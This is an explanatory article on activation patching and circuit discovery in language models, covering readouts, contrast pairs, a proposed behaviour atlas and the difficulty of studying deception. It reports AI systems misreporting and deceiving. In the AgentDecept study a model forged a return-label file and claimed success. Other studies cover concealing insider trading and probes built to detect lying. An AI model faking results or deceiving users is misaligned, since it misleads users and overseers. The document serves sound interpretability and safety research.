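# Mapping Language Model Behaviours to Internal Circuits with Activation Patching and Circuit Discovery

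## What an atlas of behaviours and circuits would contain

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains what a neural network does by studying the computations inside it. Researchers have applied it to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They have published maps that each connect one behaviour of one model, such as refusing a request or agreeing with a user who is wrong, to a small number of the model's internal parts. An atlas of behaviours and circuits would gather these maps in a common format. A reader could look up a behaviour, find the parts of a named model that produce it, and see how thoroughly researchers had tried to disprove the map. Parts of such an atlas exist, as do a few works that resemble one, but there is no complete atlas yet.

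Researchers want an atlas because behavioural tests show only what a model did on the prompts that testers tried. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that engineers design the training procedure, which determines how a model learns but not what it learns. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that may refuse a request because it represents the request as toxic, or because the request mentions a demographic group that is often mentioned in toxic text. The two mechanisms could produce identical refusals on a typical test set. But the second would also make the model wrongly refuse a polite question about that group, and someone who knew the mechanism could predict this failure without having thought of the question first.

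### How a transformer produces its output

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The program then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

Almost every current language model is a transformer, a design that dates from 2017. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, set out its arithmetic in a form that suits interpretability. The model first swaps each token for a vector, a long list of numbers, and this vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. The stream then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to it twice, once from an attention block and once from an MLP block (short for multi-layer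 perceptron):

$$x^{l,\text{mid}} = x^{l} + h^{l}_{\text{attn}}(x^{l}), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{l,\text{mid}} + h^{l}_{\text{mlp}}(x^{l,\text{mid}})$$

Here $x^{l}$ is the stream as it enters layer $l$, and the equations omit a rescaling step called normalisation. The attention block moves information between positions using several heads that work in parallel. Each head compares the vector at the current position with the vectors at that position and earlier ones, and converts the comparisons into weights that sum to one. It then adds to the current position a weighted mix of the information it extracted from those positions. The MLP block works on one position at a time and consists of thousands of neurons. Each neuron responds to some pattern in the stream and adds a fixed vector in proportion to its response. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the stream into logits.

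Each block only adds to the residual stream, so the final stream is the starting vector plus the outputs of all the heads and MLP blocks. Normalisation aside, one can calculate how much each head or block directly raised or lowered the logit of "Yes". This calculation misses indirect effects, since a head in layer 5 may write something that affects the output only through a head in layer 12.

Researchers treat the model as a graph. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) defines the nodes as components, such as the layer 5 MLP or head 10 of layer 6, and the edges as direct causal paths between them. A circuit is a sparse subgraph that preserves the behaviour when the experimenter ablates (switches off) everything outside it. The graphs are large even for small models. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) counts 1,188 components in Alibaba's Qwen3 4B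 and 234 in Google's Gemma 2 2B, an open model with 26 layers of eight heads and one MLP block each. Gemma's 234 components form about 26,500 pairs in which one could feed into the other.

### Reading a model and changing it

Heads and MLP blocks are coarse units, and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. To get cleaner units, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that reconstructs a vector from the model as a sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary. Each entry is called a feature and ideally stands for one concept. A feature is a direction in activation space. Researchers can also find directions more simply, for instance by subtracting the average activation on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from the activations. Steering means adding a direction to the residual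 stream, or removing it, while the model runs.

Probes and steering yield different kinds of evidence. Suppose a probe can tell from layer 10 whether a user's claim is false. The information is then present in layer 10, but the model may never use it. To show use, someone has to change the activation and watch the output. Mueller and colleagues express this as an indirect effect, a quantity from the statistics of causation:

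$$IE = m(x \mid z = z_1) - m(x \mid do(z = z_2))$$

The experimenter keeps the input $x$ fixed and measures an output $m$ twice, once with the component $z$ at its natural value $z_1$ and once with $z$ forced to another value $z_2$. The difference between the two measurements is the effect of that change. The value $z_2$ can be zero, an average, or an activation copied from a run on a different prompt. Researchers call the last option activation patching.

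Researchers came to insist on interventions partly because they had misread attention weights. Papers used to present the words a head weighted most as an explanation, until Serrano and Smith showed in 2019 that attention weights did not reliably indicate causal importance, as *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) recounts. Intervention results can be misread too. In *Representations in Motion* (2026), patching a handful of middle-layer heads changed both the model's answer and how its internal vectors rotate from layer to layer, while patching the same number of random heads did almost nothing to either. This supports only a common cause behind both changes, and not the claim that the rotation produces the answer, because the experiment never changed the rotation by itself.

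### One entry, field by field

The entry below is invented. The model does not exist, and the numbers only illustrate what each field holds.

| Field | What it records | Invented entry |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | The exact network | Example-3B-Instruct, release 1.1 |
| Marker | The observable sign of the behaviour | The model confirms a user's false factual claim |
| Contrast pairs | Inputs that differ only in what should switch the behaviour on | 200 pairs such as "I think the capital of Australia is Sydney. Is that right?" and the same with "They think" |
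| Readout | The number that scores the marker | Logit of "Yes" minus logit of "No": on average +2.0 with "I", −1.5 with "They" |
| Components | The parts under suspicion | Heads 3 and 9 of layer 14, head 2 of layer 17, MLP of layer 18 |
| Effect size | How far the readout moves after intervention | Patching all four from the "They" run into the "I" run lowers the readout from +2.0 to −0.6, or 74% of the gap |
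| Controls | The same intervention on comparable parts | 50 random sets of three heads and one MLP block close 3% of the gap on average |
| Scope | Where the claim has support | Short English questions of fact; no tests on opinions, long conversations or other models |
| Known failures | Where the claim breaks down | The effect falls to 20% of the gap when the claim stands in an earlier message; head 9 of layer 14 also matters for copying names |

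Each entry should record the contrast pairs and the readout because the result depends on them. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the circuits recovered by patching methods can vary strongly with the dataset, the metric and the contrast. If the invented experiment had contrasted false claims with true ones, instead of "I" with "They", it would have been a search for parts that track truth and might well have found different heads. Such work has no formal definition of "sycophancy" and uses the dataset in place of one, so an entry under that name applies only to 200 sentences on geography until someone tests more.

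Controls should cover the data as well as the components. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026), which traces refusal and sycophancy in one framework, divides 748 questions per behaviour before any circuit experiments: 256 to extract a direction, 64 to validate it, 64 to score connections, 64 to choose the size of the circuit and 300 to measure behaviour. The paper tests the finished circuit on 64 of those 300, so none of the test questions were used to select it.

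A good score on every one of these fields can still leave the mechanism underdetermined. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) collects results that suggest this. One earlier study found parallel, interchangeable pathways in Llama-2 7B, where several circuits write the answer token at once. Another found that two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, working out which of two people received something and naming the colour of an object, share about 78% of their most important heads. The invented entry includes the remark about copying names because ablating that head to reduce flattery may damage something else.

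Prediction depends on an atlas entry's scope field, and the direct evidence on scope comes from very small networks. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) examined 180 models of two or three layers on inputs unlike their training data. Disabling heads that detect violations of a nesting rule made models follow the rule less, while disabling heads with a sign-matching pattern made them follow it more. A head's type therefore indicated which way behaviour would move on unfamiliar inputs. It is much harder to tell whether this carries over to a chat model, which has hundreds of heads and loosely defined behaviours.

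### Where the idea came from, and its neighbours

In the 1990s, before transformers existed, researchers extracted mechanisms from small recurrent networks by converting them into finite-state automata, which step between a fixed set of states. The modern circuits programme began with vision models. Barez and colleagues trace it to feature visualisation studies published from 2017 onwards in the online journal *Distill*, and to Chris Olah and colleagues, who in 2020 proposed describing networks as interpretable features that weights connect into understandable algorithms. The same year, Jesse Vig and colleagues scored individual neurons and attention heads by their causal importance. Circuit studies of language models followed from 2022.

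The word atlas is also used in vision research, where Shan Carter and colleagues published the first activation atlas in *Distill* in 2019. They gathered a vision network's activations over many images, placed similar ones near each other on a plane, and drew a picture for each region showing what the network responds to there. Such an atlas shows what a layer represents but not which behaviours depend on it. *From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion* (2026) adds causal tests. It takes 16 correctly classified images per model, selects up to 16 channels that favour the current prediction, and compares them with random channels. It draws what the channels encode and intervenes on them separately, and only the interventions provide evidence about causes.

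A behaviour atlas starts from behaviours, whereas a catalogue of features starts from a model's internal units and labels each by the text that activates it. Those labels are correlational evidence, and a reader who wants to know why a model flatters still has to find out which features matter. A list of steering directions starts from behaviour but omits the circuits. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) found several modes of sycophancy that have different internal representations but rely largely on overlapping circuitry, so listing one direction per mode would suggest separate mechanisms when there may be mostly one. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) partly connects directions to components by switching off one attention head at a time and measuring how much the residual stream's projection onto an emotion direction shrinks. This measures an effect inside the model, so a high-scoring head still needs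 a test on the generated text.

### What researchers have published so far

The closest thing to a multi-behaviour atlas is *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, a July 2026 preprint by Sun, Lu and colleagues. They ran three small open models, two Gemma and one Llama, on a large collection of test datasets and grouped sparse features that respond to similar material. In Gemma2-2B this gave 270 groups, which they call parcels after the divisions of a brain map. Another language model described each parcel. They then compared good and bad responses for hallucination, social bias, refusal failure and sycophancy.

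They found that hallucination showed two different internal patterns. On questions that invite a popular misconception, false answers coincided with weak activity in fact-checking parcels. On plain factual questions, the retrieval parcels were active but poorly coordinated. An atlas would therefore need two entries for hallucination, even though users see it as a single fault.

Steering the parcels raised Gemma2-2B's refusal accuracy on a set of harmful requests from 38.3% to 98.6%, which is strong evidence that they causally affect refusal. The parcels' labels and differences in activity are weaker evidence because the measurements were taken as the model wrote its answer, so a parcel that is active during refusals may be responding to the words of the refusal. The links between parcels rest on similar weights and correlated activity, and no path from prompt to output was tested with patching.

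Wilam (2026), in *CSP-Atlas*, uses "atlas" more narrowly, for a map of 106 Python constructs in one sparse eight-layer model of code. The study separates neurons that respond to a construct from those that respond only to its keyword, for example by placing the word "break" inside a comment. It reports that for some constructs up to 62.5% of the most active neurons are specific to the concept, though the highest figure represents 10 of 16 neurons. Wilam gives 1,276 as the number of all pairings of 43 syntax types with 63 built-in objects, but the product is 2,709, so the coverage is unclear. The paper states that it makes no interventions, so its circuits are patterns of activation.

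Other maps are narrower but more detailed. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* covers two behaviours, and *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) traces sycophancy and lying to a shared circuit. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced mechanisms in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic production model, in various contexts, including addition and choosing a rhyme before writing the line that leads up to it. None of these works links a broad set of safety-relevant behaviours to patched components, with matched controls, in one collection.

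Tools for building such a collection have begun to appear. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software library, runs thirteen circuit-discovery algorithms through a common workflow, stores their results in one file format, and connects them to six diagnostics and to matched baselines. Its format could hold the components and scores of an entry like the invented one above. Experimenters would still have to supply the behaviours, contrast pairs and record of failures.

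## Behavioural markers and how they are measured

A behavioural marker is an observable sign of a behaviour that people can score by a fixed rule. "The reply confirms a false claim the user made" is a marker, because two people with the same reply and the same facts should agree on whether it applies. "The model is sycophantic" describes a trait, a tendency that holds across many situations, and it takes many markers in varied settings to support it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) shows how easily the two are confused, using the example of MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to make false statements. MASK was presented as a measure of how prone a model is to lying, but its scoring procedure also labels each answer, and at least one later study used it as a test of deception. An average over many answers can be informative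 even if a fair number of the labels are wrong. Wrong labels are a bigger problem for a circuit search, because it uses the labelled examples one by one.

A capability is something a model can do in suitable conditions, whether or not it usually does. A model that writes a fraudulent letter at a person's request evidently can produce misleading text, but the person chose to mislead. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) distinguishes this capability from deceptive selection, in which the model itself favours an output because of its misleading effect. Identifying deceptive selection requires knowing the intention behind an output, which no rule applied to the output alone can determine.

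### What patching asks of a marker

Activation patching compares runs of a model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists what such an experiment needs: a clean input, a corrupted input, a set of internal sites and a scalar metric. The metric has to be a single number because the effect of a patch is a difference between two outputs, and passages of text can't be subtracted from each other.

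The activations that the experimenter copies from one run to the other carry every difference between the two inputs. *Beyond Patching* (2026) therefore requires the inputs to differ only in the relevant feature and match in surface form, length and tokenisation. If the harmful requests in a refusal experiment are twice as long as the harmless ones, a patch transfers length along with harmfulness, and the experimenter cannot separate their effects on the score.

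Measuring a behaviour with one number can leave out most of it. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) studies models that answer questions from retrieved documents and mark their sources in square brackets. Its measure is the logit of the opening bracket minus the logit of the full stop at the end of a sentence. The experiment uses a single sentence template and keeps only examples where the two runs clearly favour opposite tokens. This is a clean test of what starts a citation, but it doesn't measure whether the citation points to the right document or whether the sentence needed one. It also excludes cases where the model was close to undecided.

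### Readouts and what each can miss

The most common readout is the logit difference between two answer tokens, $\ell_A - \ell_B$. Softmax divides every token's score by the same total, which cancels when one probability is divided by another, so

$$\ell_A - \ell_B = \log \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

The logit difference therefore does not depend on any other token. Answer probabilities of 60% and 20% give the same value as 0.6% and 0.2%, although in the second case the model will almost certainly write something else. *Test, then Route* (2026) counts a patch as a change of answer only if the two answers together keep at least 30% of the probability, so that a patch that disrupts the output is not mistaken for one that switches the answer. The difference also does not show which answer's probability changed, so *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports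 each answer's log-probability as well.

When a question has many acceptable answers, there is no natural pair of tokens to compare. *Beyond Patching* describes an alternative for these cases, the KL divergence, which measures how far the whole next-token distribution has moved. It does not measure the direction of the change, so a patch that makes a flattering reply honest and one that makes it gibberish can both score high.

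For refusal, researchers can add up the probability of a set $R$ of tokens that typically open a refusal, such as "I" or "Sorry":

$$P_{\text{refuse}}(x) = \sum_{t \in R} P(t \mid x)$$

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) uses a logit difference for the same purpose when it compares harmful with harmless prompts layer by layer. Both readouts cover only the start of the reply, but "I" also opens "I can help with that", and a model may begin politely and refuse in the third sentence. Smith and colleagues found another problem case in Google's Gemma 3 27B. A user asked a multiple-choice question about viruses, said that a correct answer would help build a weapon, and demanded a single letter. The model often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so to disrupt the user's plan. The full reply reads as an open, if clumsy, refusal, but the first token alone looks like a mistake or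 a lie.

A readout can cover a whole reply if the experimenter supplies the text. In teacher forcing, the model does not write anything. It receives a fixed reply token by token, and the experimenter records the probability it gave to each token. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), a study of models that read values off bar charts, scores answers this way because many numbers take several tokens and may share the first one. For longer replies, *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) divides by length, since every extra token would otherwise lower the score:

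$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{\log P(w_1, \dots, w_n \mid x)}{n}, \qquad S = q(y_{\text{bad}} \mid x) - q(y_{\text{good}} \mid x)$$

Here the reply $y$ consists of the tokens $w_1$ to $w_n$, and $P$ is the product of the probabilities that the model gave to each of them in turn. The study compares a misaligned reply, $y_{\text{bad}}$, with an aligned reply, $y_{\text{good}}$, to the same prompt $x$. It then subtracts the same quantity for the base model to see what fine-tuning changed. A positive result means that fine-tuning increased the model's support for the bad reply relative to the good one. The paper notes that this does not directly estimate how often the model would produce bad replies, and the model may never write either text. Averaging also reduces the effect of a single decisive word on the score. If a patch makes one such word in a 40-token reply about 55 times less likely, $q$ falls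 by only 0.1.

The margin between misaligned and aligned replies can grow without any shift towards misaligned answers if the aligned replies become less likely for an unrelated reason, such as a change of style. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) uses a similar margin with replies of matched length, and reports the misaligned and aligned terms separately where possible. A rise in the misaligned term means that the model has shifted probability towards misaligned answers.

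Projection on a direction measures a behaviour from the model's internal activations instead of its output. The experimenter takes a vector $v$ that tracks the behaviour and computes $v^{\top}h$, the extent to which an activation $h$ points along it. In a reward model, which scores replies by how much people are likely to prefer them, this is as good as reading the output because the model's last step is itself a projection. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) therefore measures a patch by $\Delta r = w_r^{\top}(h^{\text{clean}} - h^{\text{patched}})$, where $w_r$ is the model's own scoring direction. In a chat model, the experimenter has to estimate the direction from examples. A patch can then shrink the projection while later layers restore the behaviour by another route, so a smaller projection does not guarantee a change in the output.

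The measure closest to real use is the rate at which a behaviour appears when the model writes freely. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* samples replies of up to 600 tokens and uses another language model as a judge to grade their alignment and coherence. A reply counts as misaligned if its alignment grade is below 30 and its coherence grade is at least 70. The coherence threshold excludes nonsense. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* found such grades coarse because its judge used only about ten different values. A cut-off at 30 therefore mostly counted how often the judge gave one particular number, and the resulting rates failed to separate models trained on insecure code from a comparison group trained on "educational" code. A judged rate also has no gradient, which rules out the fast approximations to patching.

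Patching free text is also slow. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) covers models that write out their reasoning, where a patch at one fixed position may miss what a longer passage does. It gives a patching time of about 30 seconds per token position on a single graphics card, so one 600-token reply would take about five hours. Most researchers therefore search for circuits using a readout that takes little compute, and careful researchers then check the result on generated text.

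*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) shows what a judged rate can capture and how much it depends on the judge. Nine models carried out everyday tasks in simulated apps, under pressures such as a fake compliance notice or a broken tool. The judge compared each report to the user with a log of what the model had seen and done up to that point, and counted an accurate report of a failure as honest. In one task, the model had to forward a return label, but the attachment was unreadable. One model told the user this. Another wrote its own text file under the original filename, sent it, and reported that it had sent the printable label. The model that sent the substitute file received a higher score for task completion than the one that reported the problem.

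Deception rates ranged from zero for Claude Opus 5 to 24.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but they exclude runs without a clear verdict. GPT-6 Astra's rate of 1.7% comes from 7 deceptive runs out of 405 with a clear verdict, and another 72 were undecided. If all 72 had been deceptive, the rate would have been 16.6%. The judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, was also one of the nine models tested.

### Deception as the hard case

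Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the concept it is named after. It is hard to achieve for deception because people disagree on what deception is. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard philosophical definition as intentionally causing someone to form a false belief. Lying, by contrast, is asserting something one does not believe. A footballer's feint is therefore deception but not a lie, and novelists and mistaken witnesses say false things without lying. Williams and colleagues also warn that even a correct detector of concealment may group things that call for opposite responses. For example, a circuit that hides a model's malware-writing ability from regulators and a circuit that withholds people's home addresses both suppress information.

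In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define deceptive outputs as those that systematically induce or maintain false beliefs, whether or not there is any intention to deceive. They then ask how goal-directed the process behind the outputs was. In their example, a model tells a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. The model could produce this same sentence for different reasons. It may lack the facts and complete a familiar pattern, it may have learned from training that agreement earns approval, or it may pursue some objective, such as keeping the user engaged, that the false belief serves.

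Shi and colleagues also distinguish fabrication, omission and pragmatic distortion, which means misleading with true statements. All 50 benchmarks they surveyed test fabrication, but only nine test omission and only three touch on distortion. A "deception circuit" found with data that tests only fabrication would at best be a circuit for producing false statements. There would be no reason to expect the same circuit to be involved when a model leaves bad news out of a report.

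Shkolnikov illustrates the underlying problem with two coins. One decides between "I will trade on insider information" and "I will not", and the other between "I will admit this to the user" and "I will not". A quarter of the time, the coins produce a plan to trade and conceal it, though nothing in them represents a user. He then describes four ways in which researchers read too much into such outputs. All four can apply to one false answer. For example, a model playing an automated trader that has acted on a secret merger tip might answer "No" when its manager asks whether it received non-public information before the announcement.

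*Deferred commitment* is the error of treating a later report as evidence of an earlier decision. When a model is asked why it said "No", it may reply that it had decided from the start to protect the trade. But it computes this explanation from text that now includes the question, so the decision may not have existed before the question was asked. Shkolnikov tested this with a guessing game on two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. When he told them to secretly choose one of ten options and reply only "DONE", their later answers spread across all ten. Every run had reached the same internal state before these answers, so no run could have contained its own choice. When the prompt stated the secret choice, the models later gave it about 99.9% of the probability, which shows that they can retain a secret choice.

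*Selection misattribution* confuses the answer a model outputs with the answer it ranked highest. Chat programs usually pick tokens partly at random, so "No" can appear even if "Yes" had the higher score. In Shkolnikov's test, the models saw a log with seven warnings and had to say whether it contained more than five. The sampling settings left the false answer possible in 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen, and in those cases about one sampled answer in five was false. A false answer misleads the user whether or not the model ranked it highest, but patching the network can't explain why one run produced "No" and another "Yes", because the difference arose in the random draw.

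*Utility misattribution* assumes that a model ranks a false answer first because the falsehood has a higher payoff. The model might instead have misread the record, or tend to answer "No" to questions worded like this one. Shkolnikov varied whether the manager already knew about the tip. With the payoff held neutral, the preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen when she did not know. This is evidence that the chance to mislead affects the answer, but the effect depends heavily on wording. It was 59 points in Gemma and 25 in Qwen with positively framed questions, and 8 points and 1 point with negatively framed ones. Researchers who used only one framing in a circuit study could easily take a preference for a word to be a preference for concealment.

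*Emergence misattribution* means crediting the model with a strategy that came from somewhere else. A model that answers "No" may be following a script in the prompt or one absorbed from training data. Shkolnikov compared a prompt that gave the trader a motive to conceal with one that also spelled out the tactic. Spelling out the tactic raised concealment by a further 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. Models may still be able to work out such a tactic themselves, and the source of the concealment that occurred without it is unknown. The study is a single-author preprint, and its attempt to vary the trader's payoff failed its own checks, so it is unclear whether the models respond to the payoff from lying.

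### Whether deceptions share a mechanism

Smith and colleagues classify deception using a scale from research on animals. A stick insect deceives passively, by its shape. A dog that whines at the door to be let out to play may have learned only that whining opens doors, which they call conditioned deception. A poker player who bluffs acts on a belief about what the opponent will think. This is complex deception, the kind that worries safety researchers. Researchers can distinguish conditioned from complex deception by changing what the other party believes and checking whether the behaviour changes. Shkolnikov applies this test to a model in the experiment with the informed manager.

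Smith and colleagues expect the lower levels to have "bespoke" mechanisms, with nothing in common inside the network. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users called Alice probably has a reflex tied to that name, from which a researcher would learn little about a model that flatters. They also point out that a regular pattern of behaviour need not have its own component. A chess program may often move one piece to unmask an attack by another simply because its search keeps finding that such moves work. The paper does not test these arguments by looking for the mechanisms.

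The paper does have evidence of a more immediate problem, that many examples labelled as deception may be something else. One MASK prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who must reassure the President about a possible breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions about its rigid posture and steady voice, as though writing fiction. When asked who would write such prompts, it very often guessed an AI researcher, and it nearly always dropped the character when told to stop role-playing. When a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, getting it to drop the claim was much harder. Smith and colleagues suspect that the prompt had changed the model's beliefs about itself, in which case "I am Qwen" would be an honest mistake. A patching experiment that used contrast pairs built from such examples could find the components for role-playing or for trusting the prompt instead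 of those for deception.

The best evidence for a common signal comes from *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026). They gave Qwen3-14B tasks it could not properly complete, without telling it to deceive. The five settings included a broken tool and a missing file. Some runs ended with an honest report of the problem and others with a guess or a made-up file. For each run, they found the first step that revealed which way it would go, then discarded that step and everything after it. They averaged the remaining activations and trained a detector on 1,500 runs to tell the honest runs from the others, with a penalty to stop it from relying on the type of task.

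The detector reached an AUROC of 89.4% on 500 new runs. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive run scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing would give 50%. The detector reached 90.4% without the last seven steps before the decision, though only longer runs have that many steps to remove. The detectors averaged 51.2% when given only the first step and 80.0% when given the first ten, so the signal builds up as the task goes wrong. Li and colleagues also steered the model along the direction from deceptive to honest runs whenever the detector raised an alarm. Of 216 runs that would have ended deceptively, 121 became honest, but 13 of 48 wrongly flagged honest runs did not stay honest.

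These results are evidence against the view that each deceptive act has a separate cause, at least within this family of tasks. They are weak evidence about other kinds of deception, because all five settings involve a single model covering up a failure, and nobody has tested the detector on role-play, flattery or lies about facts. Steering every layer at once also doesn't show which heads or MLP blocks are responsible. The studies that trace lying to particular heads use much simpler statements.

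The labels in this study record whether the model's report matched what had happened, and Li and colleagues do not treat them as evidence of intent. The detector may respond to a plan to mislead, or equally to a situation, such as repeated failed searches, in which this model tends to make things up. *AgentDecept* shows that such a signal need not come from a deceiver's intentions. Zhang and colleagues fed transcripts from Gemini models through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on its activations. The probe for false claims reached an AUROC of 0.979 on 37 deceptive and 295 other runs, although GLM had written none of the reports and was not deceiving anyone. Li and colleagues avoid part of this problem by stopping before the false report appears. To test for intent, they would have to change what the user already knows about the failure, keep the task the same, and see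 whether the signal changes.

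## Activation patching

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list causal tracing, interchange intervention, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis as other names for it. Papers differ in how they build the corrupted run, which direction they copy in, and how they score the result. Each choice can change which components look important.

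### The procedure

1. Choose a readout and a contrast pair of equal length. The clean input should produce the behaviour, and the corrupted input should not.
2. Run the model on the clean input, record the readout, and store the activation of every component under study.
3. Run the model on the corrupted input and record the readout.
4. Run the corrupted input again. At one chosen component, overwrite the activation with the one stored in step 2, then let the later layers compute as usual.
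5. Record the readout and compare it with the value from step 3.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for the other components, and average over many contrast pairs.

Patching every head and MLP block in Gemma 2 2B, one at a time, takes 234 patched runs per contrast pair. Patching each of 20 token positions separately raises this to 4,680. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise starting with large pieces, such as the whole residual stream at one layer and position, before moving to single heads, neurons or features. Gradient approximations can replace most of the runs.

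Experimenters usually express the result as a share of the gap between the two unpatched runs:

$$E = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Here $m$ is the readout. Take the Sydney question from the invented atlas entry, with "I think" in the clean input and "They think" in the corrupted one. Suppose that for this pair the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No" is 3.0 in the clean run and −2.0 in the corrupted run, and that it rises to 1.0 when the experimenter copies in the clean activation of one head. The effect is then

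$$E = \frac{1.0 - (-2.0)}{3.0 - (-2.0)} = \frac{3.0}{5.0} = 0.6$$

So this one activation closes 60% of the gap, and "Yes" now outranks "No".

An effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means it fully restored the clean readout. A value below 0 means the patch moved the readout further from the clean value. If the readout had fallen to −3.0, the effect would have been −0.2, and the head's clean activation would have reduced agreement. A value above 1 means the patch overshot the clean value. For example, a patched readout of 4.0 would give an effect of 1.2. This can happen if some heads normally suppress the behaviour, because the patch restores a head that promotes "Yes" while the heads that would oppose it stay in their corrupted state. Heimersheim and Nanda describe this as an unsolved problem for judging circuits. A circuit may seem to recover the whole behaviour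 when it contains only half of the components that promote it and none of those that oppose it.

The effects of separate components need not add up to 1. A late head's activation partly reflects the outputs of the earlier heads that feed into it, so the same contribution can be counted in several scores. The ratio also becomes unstable when the clean and corrupted readouts are close, because the denominator is then almost zero.

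### Origins in causal mediation analysis

The reasoning behind activation patching comes from causal mediation analysis, a part of statistics that separates the routes by which a cause produces its effect. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, give the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects their illness. The drug then has a direct effect on the illness and an indirect effect through the aspirin, which is called the mediator.

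Vig and colleagues treated neurons and attention heads as mediators of gender bias, mainly in versions of GPT-2. In their example, the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4% after "The nurse said that", a ratio of 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the ratio rose to 13.1. To measure a neuron's indirect effect, they kept the word "nurse" but set that neuron to the value it takes for "man", which is an activation patch. Experimenters can run a model on the same sentence with and without the patch, whereas medical researchers can't observe the same patient both with and without a treatment. The study found that much of the bias effect passed through relatively few components.

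Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, applied the idea to facts and called their version causal tracing. A clean input might be "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model completes with "Seattle". For the corrupted run, they kept the sentence but added random noise to the vectors representing "The Space Needle". They then restored one internal state at a time to its clean value.

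In GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers recall facts about a subject and that attention later carries them to the end of the sentence.

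### Denoising and noising

The procedure above, called denoising, copies clean activations into the corrupted run to test whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. An experimenter can also test whether the model needs the clean activation to maintain the behaviour by copying corrupted activations into the clean run, which is called noising. For noising, the share of the gap is $(m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{patched}})/(m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}})$. The 74% in the invented atlas entry is a noising result, since that experiment patched from the "They" run into the "I" run.

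The two directions can give opposite results. For example, a model might have a clean readout of 3.0, a corrupted readout of −2.0, and two heads, A and B, that feed the answer. The table shows the readout after patching only head A.

| How the heads combine | Noising A in the clean run | Denoising A in the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| Either head suffices | 3.0: no change | 3.0: full restoration |
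| The model needs both heads | −2.0: full loss | −2.0: no change |
| Each head adds half | 0.5: half the gap lost | 0.5: half the gap restored |

If either head A or head B is enough to produce the behaviour, noising A has no effect because B still has its clean value, and denoising A fully restores the behaviour. If the model needs both heads, noising A destroys the behaviour, while denoising A has no effect because B is still corrupted.

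Heimersheim and Nanda give a toy circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". Noising identifies the head, the neuron and the vectors for both words, while denoising identifies only the neuron. Restoring the head alone fails because "Peace" is still missing, but restoring the neuron works because its stored activation comes from a run in which everything before it was intact.

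Experimenters usually display a sweep as a heat map, with darker cells for larger effects. A blank cell is weak evidence that a component plays no part. On a noising map, the cell may belong to a head whose work another head can take over, and on a denoising map, to a head that has an effect only when another component is patched too. A dark cell on a denoising map may mark a late component that only passes on the results of earlier ones. In the extreme case, patching the residual stream after the last layer at the final position always gives an effect of 1, because the model computes the logits from it.

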